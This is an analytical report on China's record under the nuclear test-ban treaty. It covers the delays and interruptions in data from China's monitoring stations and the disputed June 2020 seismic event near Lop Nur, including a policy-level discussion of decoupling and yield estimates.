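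Sha's later recollections also suggest distrust. In *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (Heilmann 2016), he said, speaking of the International Atomic Energy Agency, that China had at first been "very suspicious of all institutions established by the developed countries", but that China's attitude had become quite favourable by 1995.

### Why China signed

China had finished the tests it needed before it signed the treaty. It promised in October 1993 to conclude a treaty by 1996, just after carrying out the first full-scale test of a warhead for a new long-range missile, the DF-31. It conducted its last test on 29 July 1996, the day the conference resumed, and announced a moratorium. Signing was therefore a smaller sacrifice than it would have been a few years earlier, although China's weapons scientists had serious misgivings about giving up future tests.

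Rejecting the treaty would have hurt China diplomatically. After France stopped in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had suspended its grant aid in protest, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had complained about pollution from Lop Nur. Gill and Medeiros conclude in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that international pressure and concern for China's image largely drove its decision to accept the treaty. China had presented itself for decades as a champion of disarmament and of the developing world, so opposing a treaty that nearly all developing countries supported would have been awkward.

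According to the summary of Zou's report at CISAC, China was "not entirely satisfied" but considered the text balanced and the best it could get. The summary adds that Beijing wanted a peaceful environment for economic growth and already had an effective nuclear force. China had also won its other demand, that the treaty not take effect without India, Pakistan and Israel.

China continued to complain about inspections. According to CAPSS (2026), a brief from an Indian think tank, Sha listed several disappointments after the treaty was adopted. In a statement accompanying its signature, China again opposed "the abuse of verification rights by any country", including through espionage. Secretary of State Christopher appears to have written to Foreign Minister Qian Qichen that the United States understood this concern.

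The dispute did not prevent practical cooperation. *Joint US/PRC CTBT OSI Simulation Exercises* (Filarowski 1998), presented at a seminar in Shanghai in 1998, describes joint American and Chinese exercises that simulated on-site inspections.

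## China's test-ban monitoring stations and the delays in their data

The first data from China's 11 monitoring stations reached Vienna more than 17 years after China signed the CTBT, and transmissions later stopped for over a year.

| Period | Chinese data reaching Vienna |
|---|---|
| 1996 to December 2013 | None |
| January 2014 to 2018 | Several stations, six of them by December 2016 |
| 2018 to August 2019 | None from the five certified stations |
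| Since August 2019 | All five certified stations, with a sixth certified in 2025 |

In 2020 the United States accused China of blocking data from its monitoring stations, while the CTBTO said it and China had been negotiating operating contracts. Both accounts can be true, because a government can withhold data while it negotiates.

### How a reading gets from Hailar to Vienna

One of China's two primary seismic stations is at Hailar, in the far northeast. It is an array of nine instruments, and analysts can locate a tremor by comparing when it reached each one. A recording facility collects the nine signals and passes them to the national data centre in Beijing. A separate part of the centre's network then relays them to Vienna, according to the CTBTO's *2017* (2017), a notice about newly certified stations. A radionuclide station works more slowly. Staff in Guangzhou take one air sample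 a day, test it for radioactive substances and send the results to Vienna, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN showed in *Total Ban on Nuclear Weapons Tests*.

Routing data through Beijing gives the government a single place to stop it. Altering the data undetected would be harder, because a station must authenticate its data to be certified, and this lets staff in Vienna check that nobody has changed the readings on the way.

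Most of the people who run the stations are civilians. The Institute of Geophysics, part of China's earthquake agency, helped set up the two primary seismic stations. Disease control agencies run the radionuclide stations in Beijing and Lanzhou, and a provincial radiation monitoring centre runs the one in Guangzhou.

However, the armed forces oversee the arrangement. In 2013 the military's General Armament Department was in charge of China's technical cooperation with the CTBTO, according to the CTBTO's *China's Foreign Minister Wang Yi reaffirms commitment to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2013). When the head of the CTBTO visited Beijing in 2016, he met a general from the equipment development department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

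### Certification and operating contracts

Installing a station means preparing the site and fitting the equipment until the station is ready to send data. The station then goes through a period of testing and evaluation, under a separate contract, when it sends data to Vienna for the CTBTO to assess its performance. The CTBTO certifies the station once it meets all the technical requirements.

After certification, many operators sign a further contract for post-certification activities. The CTBTO pays them a fixed price to run the station, carry out preventive maintenance and report on their work every month. In 2018 these contracts cost $19.1 million and covered 177 facilities, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2018* (2019), or about $108,000 each on average. For auxiliary seismic stations, however, the treaty makes the host pay the regular running costs.

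Such contracts are harder to arrange without a facility agreement, which China still lacks. An agreement would also cover taxes and the CTBTO's legal immunities. The CTBTO has complained that missing agreements sometimes cause "major delays" in keeping certified stations running.

### Working stations with no connection

China's stations were producing data before they were connected to Vienna. The radionuclide station in Lanzhou detected radioactivity from the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, nearly three years before Vienna received any data from China. The station's operator, Meng Lei, later said that the readings had helped give local people accurate information (CTBTO's *First station certified in China* (2016)). Ten of the 11 stations were operational by September 2013, according to the CTBTO's *Technical training for Chinese station managers*.

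The CTBTO gave only a brief official explanation, saying in August 2013 that it had spent two years in talks with the Chinese authorities to overcome "technical and other issues" with the data. By then, installing ten stations had cost about $11 million. Construction probably accounts for part of the delay before 2011, but it cannot explain why finished stations remained unconnected.

The deadlock ended quickly after Lassina Zerbo became head of the CTBTO. He visited China within days of taking office in August 2013 and met both the foreign minister, Wang Yi, and Zhang Yulin, a deputy head of the General Armament Department. The two sides agreed at the meeting with Zhang that China would start sending data. Chinese station managers went to Vienna for two days of training in September, and data began to arrive on 1 January 2014 (CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014)).

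The first data arrived less than five months after the agreement, so any technical problems that remained when it was reached must have been fairly small. The main obstacle was probably that the military had not yet made a decision. The military's reasons are not public. Chinese negotiators had distrusted parts of the network's design in the 1990s, and connecting the stations meant sharing their recordings with every signatory, including the United States. China also had little to gain, since the CTBTO already made other countries' data available to it.

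### The North Korean tests

North Korea conducted its first three nuclear tests, in 2006, 2009 and 2013, while the Chinese stations were unconnected. The network still detected all three, and after the February 2013 test it was the only system in the world to pick up radioactivity from the explosion.

Chinese data could nevertheless have been useful. Physics Today's *China agrees to participate in nuclear test ban data sharing* (2013) reported that the United States and its allies had limited ability to detect xenon from the 2013 test, which could have shown whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium. Two of China's three radionuclide stations could detect noble gases such as xenon. The missing data would be needed to determine whether the wind carried any xenon to them.

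The timing gives little support to the idea that China held back its data to shield North Korea from scrutiny. China agreed to share the data six months after the third nuclear test, when North Korea was clearly going to remain a concern. Chinese stations were sending data when North Korea tested again, twice in 2016 and once in 2017.

### Five certifications in a year

The CTBTO tested the Chinese stations for almost three years before it certified any of them. It held a ceremony on 16 December 2016 to mark the certification of the Lanzhou radionuclide station. Five other Chinese stations were regularly sending data at the time. General Feng Danyu, of the Central Military Commission's equipment department, told Zerbo that this "shows to the outside world China's positive attitude toward the CTBT".

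The CTBTO certified four more Chinese stations in 2017: the Guangzhou radionuclide station on 13 September, the seismic arrays at Hailar and Lanzhou on 27 November, and the Beijing radionuclide station on 8 December. It said that all four filled important gaps in its coverage.

China was late, but other countries were also still completing stations in 2018, when the CTBTO certified a radionuclide station in Thailand, an auxiliary seismic station in Ethiopia and an Australian infrasound station. China stood out because so many of its stations were ready but not connected. In August 2013, about 85 per cent of the network's facilities were installed and sending data to Vienna, and none of them was Chinese.

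### The stop in 2018

Zerbo returned to China in early 2018 to celebrate the four new certifications. At some point that year, all five certified stations stopped sending data. The exact date is not public, but the State Department later said the interruption had lasted more than a year when it ended in August 2019, so it must have begun by August 2018.

The CTBTO did little to draw attention to the missing data. In his opening message to the *Annual Report 2018*, dated April 2019, Zerbo praised the Chinese certifications as "a significant step towards the completion of our monitoring network". He did not mention that the stations had by then sent no data for at least eight months. The CTBTO depends on the goodwill of its hosts, which is a reason to treat its public explanations of their behaviour with some caution.

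### The American charge

The interruption became a public dispute on 15 April 2020, when the State Department released a summary of its annual report on arms control compliance. In the summary, the department accused China of "frequently blocking the flow of data" from its stations. It also cited extensive digging at Lop Nur, the use of chambers to contain explosions, and signs that China was preparing to operate the test site year-round.

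The department said these activities together raised concerns about whether China was observing a "zero-yield" standard, which the United States defines as carrying out no nuclear test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Diplomat's *What's Behind US 'Concerns' About Possible Chinese Nuclear Testing?* (2020) pointed out that a concern is weaker than an accusation. In the same summary, the department stated outright that Russia had conducted experiments with a nuclear yield, but it did not say this about China.

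The US State Department's full report, *2020 Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2020), followed in June and stated that China had sent no data from the certified stations in 2019 until August. Officials also conceded that there were "other, more plausible explanations" for this than prohibited activity at the test site, though they could not rule such activity out. The passage on China in the April summary, which had made the headlines, omitted this concession.

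### The CTBTO's reply

A CTBTO spokeswoman gave a different account to the Wall Street Journal, whose article Fox Business reprinted as *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern*. She said data from all the certified stations "was interrupted in 2018", after testing and certification had ended. The CTBTO and the Chinese operators were then negotiating post-certification contracts. They concluded the talks in August 2019, and all five stations resumed transmission. She added that there had been virtually no interruption since September 2019.

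China's published response, as quoted in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020), did not address the missing data. The foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, said that China was committed to its testing moratorium and had made important contributions to the CTBTO's work. He then criticised the United States for saying that it would not seek to ratify the treaty.

The contract talks explain the timing well, since the data stopped after the testing phase ended and resumed when the contracts were in place. The talks also explain why stations run by several different agencies stopped and restarted together.

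They do not explain why the data had to stop. Chinese stations had been sending data since 2014 without a post-certification contract, so the equipment did not need one. Elsewhere, at least 120 certified facilities had no such contract at the end of 2018, though most of these were probably auxiliary seismic stations, which their hosts pay for. The spokeswoman also did not say who had interrupted the transmission.

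The operators may have stopped work because their testing contracts had run out and they were no longer being paid. Beijing may also have held back the data to get better terms. Money alone was probably not the problem. At the average 2018 price, contracts for five stations would have cost roughly $540,000 a year, a trivial sum for the Chinese government. Taxes, customs and legal immunities could have taken longer to settle because China had no facility agreement. The CTBTO has not said what the two sides disagreed about.

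The interruptions came after certification was over. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the test ban, was therefore too generous in calling them part of the normal certification process. He did not name another country whose certified stations had all stopped sending data for a year while it negotiated contracts.

The State Department's wording also has problems. "Blocking" is fair if Beijing chose to withhold the data, which it probably did. But "frequently" implies repeated interruptions, and the department gave dates for only one. It also dated the certifications to 2018, but the CTBTO had issued them in 2016 and 2017. The department dropped the charge from the following year's report, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

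### Could the silence have hidden a test?

The best argument for suspicion is that the data stopped in 2018, the year in which China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments", according to an August 2019 State Department statement (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). However, that phrase is broad enough to include experiments without a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the treaty allows.

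Switching off the Chinese stations would have done little to hide an explosion at Lop Nur. None of the 11 stations is in Xinjiang, where the test site lies. The nearest primary seismic station in China is at Lanzhou, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The network's station in eastern Kazakhstan, outside China's control, is closer. Losing Lanzhou and Hailar would have made a small event somewhat harder to locate and identify, but other stations would still have covered the area. Losing the radionuclide station in Lanzhou might have mattered more, since a west wind could have carried leaking debris towards it.

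In August 2019, the month in which China's data returned, an explosion at a Russian weapons test site released radioactivity. Two days later the two monitoring stations nearest the site went offline, shortly before a plume would probably have reached them, according to The Moscow Times (2019). Russian officials blamed communication and network problems. The outage was short, local and well timed, as one would expect if a government wanted to hide something specific. China's outage, by contrast, affected every certified station in the country for more than a year, although a long outage could also help a government hide something because it does not point to a particular date.

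Long gaps in data can also have innocent causes. A damaged cable stopped part of a British-hosted hydroacoustic station in the Indian Ocean from sending data in March 2014, and transmission resumed only in 2026, according to the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*. But the cable damage was publicly known, whereas neither China nor the CTBTO has claimed that a technical fault stopped the Chinese stations from sending data.

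The contract dispute is therefore the most likely explanation for the interruption, and the evidence that China was hiding a test is weak. Even so, China faced no penalty for the long interruption and did not have to explain it publicly.

American officials have since complained about the stations' locations as well. In February 2026, according to the Star Tribune, one official said that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own test site in Nevada. China's ambassador rejected the American accusations as unfounded. The complaint about location is more serious than the one about interrupted data, because a station near Lop Nur would improve the chance of detecting a very small explosion, and even uninterrupted data from Lanzhou would not make up for the lack of one.

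### The stations in 2026

After the data returned, certification stalled for years. China had five certified stations at the end of 2017 and still had five in November 2023, when Robert Floyd, Zerbo's successor, first visited the country as head of the CTBTO. The CTBTO reported that he stressed the importance of making progress on the rest.

The sixth certification, for the infrasound station at Kunming in the southwest, came in 2025, about 12 years after Zerbo attended a ceremony for the station's installation in August 2013. Floyd handed over the certificate in Beijing on 24 October. At the same event, he and Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, launched the certification of the auxiliary seismic stations at Sheshan and Xi'an (Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2025)).

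The table combines the certification dates with the status that the CTBTO listed for each facility in August 2026.

| Facility | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lanzhou | Radionuclide | Certified December 2016 |
| Guangzhou | Radionuclide | Certified September 2017 |
| Hailar | Primary seismic | Certified November 2017 |
| Lanzhou | Primary seismic | Certified November 2017 |
| Beijing | Radionuclide | Certified December 2017 |
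| Kunming | Infrasound | Certified 2025 |
| Sheshan | Auxiliary seismic | Installed, certification launched October 2025 |
| Xi'an | Auxiliary seismic | Installed, certification launched October 2025 |
| Baijiatuan | Auxiliary seismic | Installed |
| Kunming | Auxiliary seismic | Installed |
| Beijing | Infrasound | Under construction |
| Beijing | Radionuclide laboratory | Planned |

The laboratory is listed as planned, but according to the CTBTO's account of Floyd's 2023 visit, the national data centre in Beijing already hosts it. The laboratory may be working for China's own purposes while its CTBTO approval is pending.

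China still lags well behind the rest of the network in station certification. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the 321 stations worldwide, or 91 per cent, were certified at the end of 2025, compared with six of China's 11. Eight stations worldwide were installed but uncertified, including China's four auxiliary seismic stations, which had been in place since at least 2013.

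China has built or begun building every station on its list, which is more than some hosts have done. Elsewhere, work had not started on 13 stations at the end of 2025, and another five were in initial contract negotiations. China's delays come later, when a finished station has to be connected, tested and certified.

Beijing presents each step as proof of good faith. Floyd wrote on social media that the two new certifications demonstrated China's commitment to multilateralism. Asked about his remarks, the foreign ministry restated its support for disarmament, according to Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025). Such praise is easy for the CTBTO to offer and gives China a reason to continue, but it also rewards China for work that many other hosts finished long ago.

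### How reliable the data has been since 2019

There is little public evidence on this. The spokeswoman's assurance that transmission had been almost continuous covered only September 2019 to April 2020. No further shutdown on the scale of the one in 2018 has come to light, and American officials would have had good reason to publicise one.

The CTBTO's maintenance records suggest ordinary wear. In 2025 the radionuclide stations in Lanzhou and Guangzhou were both visited for maintenance or repair. Guangzhou was also among the stations for which equipment had to be bought urgently because they had stopped working properly or were at risk of doing so. The CTBTO was also replacing ageing equipment at the seismic arrays in Hailar and Lanzhou. Such work can interrupt data temporarily, but it also shows that the CTBTO and the Chinese operators are still investing in the stations.

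In May 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* repeated the accusation that Beijing had restricted the flow of data from its stations. The only interruption whose dates are public had ended almost seven years earlier.

### Help with inspections that cannot yet take place

China has been more forthcoming about preparing for on-site inspections, despite its long fight in Geneva to limit them. In November 2013, while its stations were still unconnected, it was due to host a technical workshop in Yangzhou, Jiangsu province. The workshop would help prepare for a large exercise in Jordan the following year, in which the CTBTO would rehearse searching a suspected test site.

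Chinese engineers also developed mobile equipment that inspectors could use to detect radioactive noble gases, and China contributed it to the CTBTO. China had already accepted in Geneva that inspectors could look for these gases on site.

The help is useful and carries little risk for China while the treaty is not in force. Chinese specialists can influence the equipment and procedures, and they learn what an inspection team would look for. This knowledge would help China conduct an inspection elsewhere or prepare for one at home.

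China has also offered to train people who work with the network's data. During Floyd's visit in 2023, it agreed that its national data centre would host a 2024 workshop for experts from similar centres around the world. The CTBTO planned its next full-scale inspection exercise, the first since Jordan, for 2026 in Namibia.

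## The disputed seismic event near Lop Nur on 22 June 2020

On 22 June 2020 a seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded a faint tremor from near Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. More than five years later the United States said the tremor came from a secret nuclear test, which China denies. The public evidence is consistent with a small explosion, but most of it comes from a single station, and seismic waves alone cannot show that an explosion was nuclear.

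### The American accusation

Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, made the charge in a speech at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026, without offering evidence. The text is in DiNanno's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). He said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, had prepared for tests of hundreds of tons, and had carried out "one such yield producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020. His wording leaves it unclear whether the 2020 explosion was itself that large. He also said that the Chinese military had hidden its tests by decoupling, or setting off a device in a large underground space to muffle it.

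Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave some details 11 days later in a talk transcribed in the Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw* (2026). The event took place at 09:18 GMT, had a magnitude of 2.75 and appeared in the data of station PS23 at Makanchi in Kazakhstan. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He said it did not look like a mine blast, because miners set off their charges in a rapid series, and that it was "entirely not consistent with an earthquake". He mentioned additional data without describing it and gave no yield.

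The State Department had reported "concerns" about Lop Nur since 2019, but according to the Arms Control Association, DiNanno's speech was the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a CTBT signatory.

American officials seem to have suspected a test at the time. Two people familiar with the monitoring of Chinese nuclear sites said reports of low-yield activity at Lop Nur circulated in the State Department and the Pentagon in 2020 (Reader Supported News' *U.S. Accuses China of Secretive Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Agreements Lapse*). A former senior official told CNN that the government had since declassified the information, which explains how DiNanno could talk about it but not why the government waited so long.

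Part of the reason may be technical. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, suggest that American experiments with conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023 may have helped analysts interpret the older data. Politics may also have contributed. DiNanno raised the Chinese tests while explaining President Trump's order to resume American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. By August 2026 Yeaw was arguing that the suspected tests justified American preparations to resume testing (Salem 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). The accusation was useful to the administration, though that does not make it false.

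No other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge by 17 February, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a brief from the Polish research institute PISM.

### China's denial

Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. He urged Washington to recommit to the testing moratorium that the five major nuclear powers observe. CGTN reported that the ministry also called the charge a political manoeuvre "aimed at seeking nuclear hegemony".

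Lin spoke six days before Yeaw released the time and magnitude, so he had no specific signal to explain. China's ambassador in Geneva knew those details when he rejected the "unfounded accusations" on 23 February. China could have replied most usefully with an innocent explanation that others could check, such as the location of a mine that was blasting that afternoon, but none has come to light.

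### Two statements from Vienna

The CTBTO's first response appeared to clear China. On 6 February 2026, Floyd (2026) said in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the network had detected nothing on 22 June 2020 "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding.

On 17 February, the day Yeaw gave the exact time, Floyd reported that the network had detected "two very small seismic events" at 09:18 GMT, 12 seconds apart. He said both were far too small for analysts to determine their cause from this data alone.

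The two statements are compatible. The network can identify an explosion of about 500 tons or more, roughly 3 per cent of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. It also records many smaller events, but its data cannot establish what caused them. The first statement was therefore accurate, but readers could easily think it cleared China, which the data could not do. Yeaw complained that the CTBTO had claimed it could detect any test anywhere and had "come late to the party" in admitting its limits.

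The second event complicates the American account of a single explosion. The CTBTO's estimated positions for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. If those positions are accurate, the events probably had separate causes. But location estimates for such weak signals can be far off. If the two events happened in the same place, the second could have been rock collapsing after a blast. Both events could also have been small earthquakes.

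### Which stations recorded it

PS23, a CTBTO station at Makanchi, is almost certainly the one that negotiators moved closer to Lop Nur in 1996. Makanchi is near the Chinese border, and PS23 is the only primary seismic station the treaty lists in Kazakhstan. Without the 1996 move, there might be no public evidence about the 2020 event. The station is still about 450 miles (720 kilometres) from the test site, according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026).

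It is not publicly known whether Chinese stations contributed to the detection. ThePrint reported that Floyd attributed it to PS23, and he mentions no Chinese station in either of his written statements. China's five certified stations had been transmitting again since August 2019, so their data for 22 June 2020 probably reached Vienna. The data may have been of little use because the stations are so far from Lop Nur.

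### What independent analysts found

The Arms Control Association reported that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 09:18 GMT. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and mainly produces compressional waves, which push and pull the ground in the direction they travel. An earthquake, in which two blocks of rock slide past each other, usually produces more shear waves, which move the ground from side to side.

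The pattern therefore favours an explosion, but only weakly. An earthquake's shear waves are stronger in some directions than in others, so a single station may lie where they are faint. Data from several stations around the source would rule this out. NORSAR warned that earthquakes can look like explosions when the observations come mainly from one good station, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the American charge.

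Natural earthquakes happen near the test site, including one of magnitude 4.8 in February 2022. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (2022) found that its waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests. Analysts could make that comparison because many stations recorded the earthquake clearly. The June 2020 event, at magnitude 2.75, produced ground motion about 100 times weaker.

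In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), the seismologist Ivan Kitov searched the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method than standard processing, which detects signals by a sudden rise in energy above the background noise. He compared the recordings with those of 76 known events in the region. This method can detect a weak signal that has the same shape as a known one even when its energy doesn't stand out, which can lower the detection threshold about tenfold.

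Kitov's search produced 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, whereas the CTBTO's reviewed catalogue lists only one for those three days. The 30 events came from automatic processing, and analysts would still have to review them. Most of the 30 occurred during a nine-hour period of the day and in places with a history of activity, which suggested open-pit mining and other industry. Mine blasts are therefore a serious alternative explanation for small signals in the region, although Yeaw rejected that explanation for the disputed event.

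The study does not establish what happened at 09:18. Kitov worked from news reports that gave only the date, and does not say whether any of the 12 events matches the signals in question. The search could also easily have missed an explosion in a tunnel with no recent seismic activity nearby. At regional distances, the method finds only events within several kilometres of a known one, and the 76 templates had to cover more than half a million square kilometres. The templates came from a catalogue that begins in 2003, so none was a Chinese nuclear test.

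The one event in the official catalogue is irrelevant to the dispute. It had a magnitude of 3.9 and occurred at 10:38 GMT, more than an hour after the disputed signals. It is almost certainly the magnitude 4.1 event that Rodgers and Bermudez found in American records and dismissed because it was about 200 kilometres from the test site.

Satellite images are also inconclusive. Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But China could have finished digging before March or used another part of the site, and an underground explosion of this size might leave no mark on the surface.

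### How decoupling works

In an ordinary underground test, the device sits tightly against the rock, and much of the shock goes into the ground. In a decoupled test, the device hangs in a large chamber. The blast spreads out before it reaches the walls, so the pressure on them is lower and the seismic waves are weaker. The US nuclear weapons agency compares the effect to a stealth aircraft looking small on radar (NNSA 2026).

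The reduction depends on the rock and the shape of the chamber. According to a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences report cited by the Arms Control Association, the largest on record is a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and the factors for hard rock are 20 to 40. Kitov estimates a factor of only about 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-like chambers, based on chemical explosions.

A tremor's magnitude also gives a rough idea of the size of the explosion. A common formula for tests in hard rock, which seismologists derived from Soviet explosions in Kazakhstan, is:

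magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The formula fits China's past tests reasonably well. Waldhauser gives a range of yields for Lop Nur from about 1 kiloton at magnitude 4.5 to about 650 kilotons at magnitude 6.5. For a magnitude of 2.75, the formula gives a yield of 0.0054 kilotons, or about 5 tons, assuming no decoupling. Weitz, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, reports the same estimate.

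The table applies the formula to a 300-ton test and then works backwards from the tremor that PS23 recorded.

| Setting | Reduction | A 300-ton test looks like | Its magnitude | Real yield behind magnitude 2.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed in hard rock | None | 300 tons | 4.1 | 5 tons |
| Tunnel-like chamber | 5 to 10 times | 30 to 60 tons | 3.3 to 3.5 | 27 to 54 tons |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 8 to 15 tons | 2.9 to 3.1 | 110 to 220 tons |
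| Cavity in a salt dome | 70 times | 4 tons | 2.7 | 380 tons |

These figures are approximate because the formula is based on much larger explosions and an error of 0.3 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of 2.5. Even so, if the tremor was an explosion, its yield could have been anywhere from a few tons to a few hundred tons, depending on how well China muffled it.

The salt-dome figure probably does not apply, because China carried out its known tests in granite and other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the area suitable for decoupling because Lop Nur is a salt lake, but a dry lake bed is very different from a thick underground salt dome. In hard rock, a well-decoupled test of 100 or 200 tons would produce a tremor of this size.

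Muffling such a test would require digging a large cavity. Kitov estimates that hiding a 1-kiloton explosion requires a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres. If the volume needed is proportional to the yield, a 300-ton explosion requires a radius of about 13 metres, which means removing about 10,000 cubic metres of rock. Gas can also escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test. Neither CTBTO statement reports any radioactive traces, although such a small explosion might not have released enough gas to detect far away.

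In September 2026, US officials gave the Wall Street Journal a different figure for the explosion's yield, 10 tons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). This figure is hard to reconcile with effective decoupling, because a 10-ton explosion in a large hard-rock cavity should have produced a magnitude of about 1.7 to 2.0, well below 2.75. The officials may have meant the apparent yield, or the decoupling may have worked badly, but the US government has not published enough to tell.

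### What the 500-ton limit means

A 300-ton test would fall below the CTBTO's stated level of 500 tons even if China did not try to muffle it. By the same formula, 500 tons corresponds to a magnitude of 4.2, which agrees well with Kitov's estimate that the CTBTO's reviewed catalogue for the region is complete only down to about magnitude 4.

But the instruments can pick up explosions smaller than 500 tons, as the disputed tremor shows. Near a known test site, analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of old explosions. A 2020 report by two specialists at an American weapons laboratory, cited by the Arms Control Association, found that such comparisons might reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less. Identifying a signal's cause is harder. Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, told the Conference on Disarmament that the network cannot determine the origin of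 everything it detects, "at least not with today's technology".

In theory, decoupling could hide most of a larger test's yield. A hard-rock cavity that reduced the signal by a factor of 20 would make a 10-kiloton explosion look like a 500-ton one. But the cavity would have to be more than 80 metres across, and China would have to stop radioactive gas from escaping.

Smaller tests are easier to hide, but weapons designers learn less from them. According to the 2012 report, tests with yields below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could improve more advanced designs. If the 2020 event was a nuclear explosion, its military value therefore depends heavily on how well China muffled it. Rodgers and Bermudez add that the event could have been an accident. An American safety test in 1957 unexpectedly yielded 500 tons.

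### What an inspection could have settled

A visit soon after 22 June 2020 could have resolved much of the dispute. Inspectors could have checked whether a mine was operating at the estimated position, and temporary seismic sensors could have looked for aftershocks. Air and soil samples might have contained radioactive xenon or argon. If these methods had pointed to a tunnel, drilling could have brought up radioactive debris, the strongest evidence of a nuclear explosion.

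Choosing where to inspect would have been difficult. Under the CTBT an inspection area may extend no more than 50 kilometres in any direction, so a single area could not include both of the CTBTO's estimated positions. Washington would have had to choose one, or use its own intelligence to name a particular tunnel. China could also have used managed access to protect secrets from its earlier tests. If inspectors had found nothing, they might have searched the wrong place.

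An inspection today would be harder still. Any radioactive xenon from 2020 has decayed. Inspectors who found other radioactive debris would have to show that it did not come from an earlier test, because China carried out at least 22 underground nuclear explosions at Lop Nur between 1969 and 1996, by Waldhauser's count. However, any long-lived isotopes that a 2020 explosion would have left should still be there, and the mixture of isotopes could help to date the debris.

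No government can request an on-site inspection under the CTBT until the treaty is in force, and even then the United States would need 30 votes on the Executive Council for one to go ahead.

The two sides of the American debate draw opposite lessons from the event. In October 2026 the US mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", and Yeaw argued that the treaty's system cannot verify a ban on explosions of every size. Floyd replies that the negotiators never meant the monitoring stations to work alone, and added consultations, confidence-building measures and inspections to deal with explosions of less than 500 tons. Yeaw is right that no inspection could catch every tiny test. But the United States is criticising a system that has never been able to use inspections, its most powerful tool, partly because the United States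 has not ratified the treaty.

### Proposals for visits and sensors

Governments could agree to some checks without the treaty. Floyd has said that voluntary steps are possible and that the network could be made more sensitive at a cost. Rodgers and Bermudez proposed reciprocal visits to Lop Nur, the American site in Nevada and the Russian site on Novaya Zemlya. More controversially, they suggested that if the United States insists on testing, the nuclear powers could permit explosions below about 500 tons and monitor them openly, which would end disputes over tiny tests by giving up the complete ban.

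On 1 May 2026 the United States, Britain and France proposed talks among the five major nuclear powers on ways to detect tests of any size. The head of NNSA made a similar suggestion in 2023. The Arms Control Association notes that the measures under discussion might not include site visits.

Seismic sensors close to the tunnels would be less intrusive than visits and better at detecting small tests, because they would run all the time. They would also make it easier to tell an explosion from an earthquake or a mine blast. Yeaw said that China had refused to allow such stations near Lop Nur (Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026)). He did not say when, and China's account of those talks is not public. If his account is right, the refusal is the strongest evidence against China's openness, because sensors would also protect China from false accusations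 if it were innocent.

### The confidential talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials were due to discuss nuclear weapons in Geneva on 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after DiNanno's speech (Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026)). On 24 September, the day President Xi met President Trump at the White House, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments had since been holding confidential talks on China's growing arsenal and the alleged test. According to Williams's *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (2026), they had met on the sidelines of gatherings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, and Washington had asked China to respond to the accusation.

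Six days later the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada site to study how to detect decoupled tests. NNSA explicitly linked the experiment to the alleged Chinese explosion. Researchers measured ground motion, low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals, and tracked how radioactive tracers spread. The results should clarify what signals a decoupled explosion produces and may help analysts reinterpret the 2020 recordings, but they cannot make up for how few of those recordings there are.

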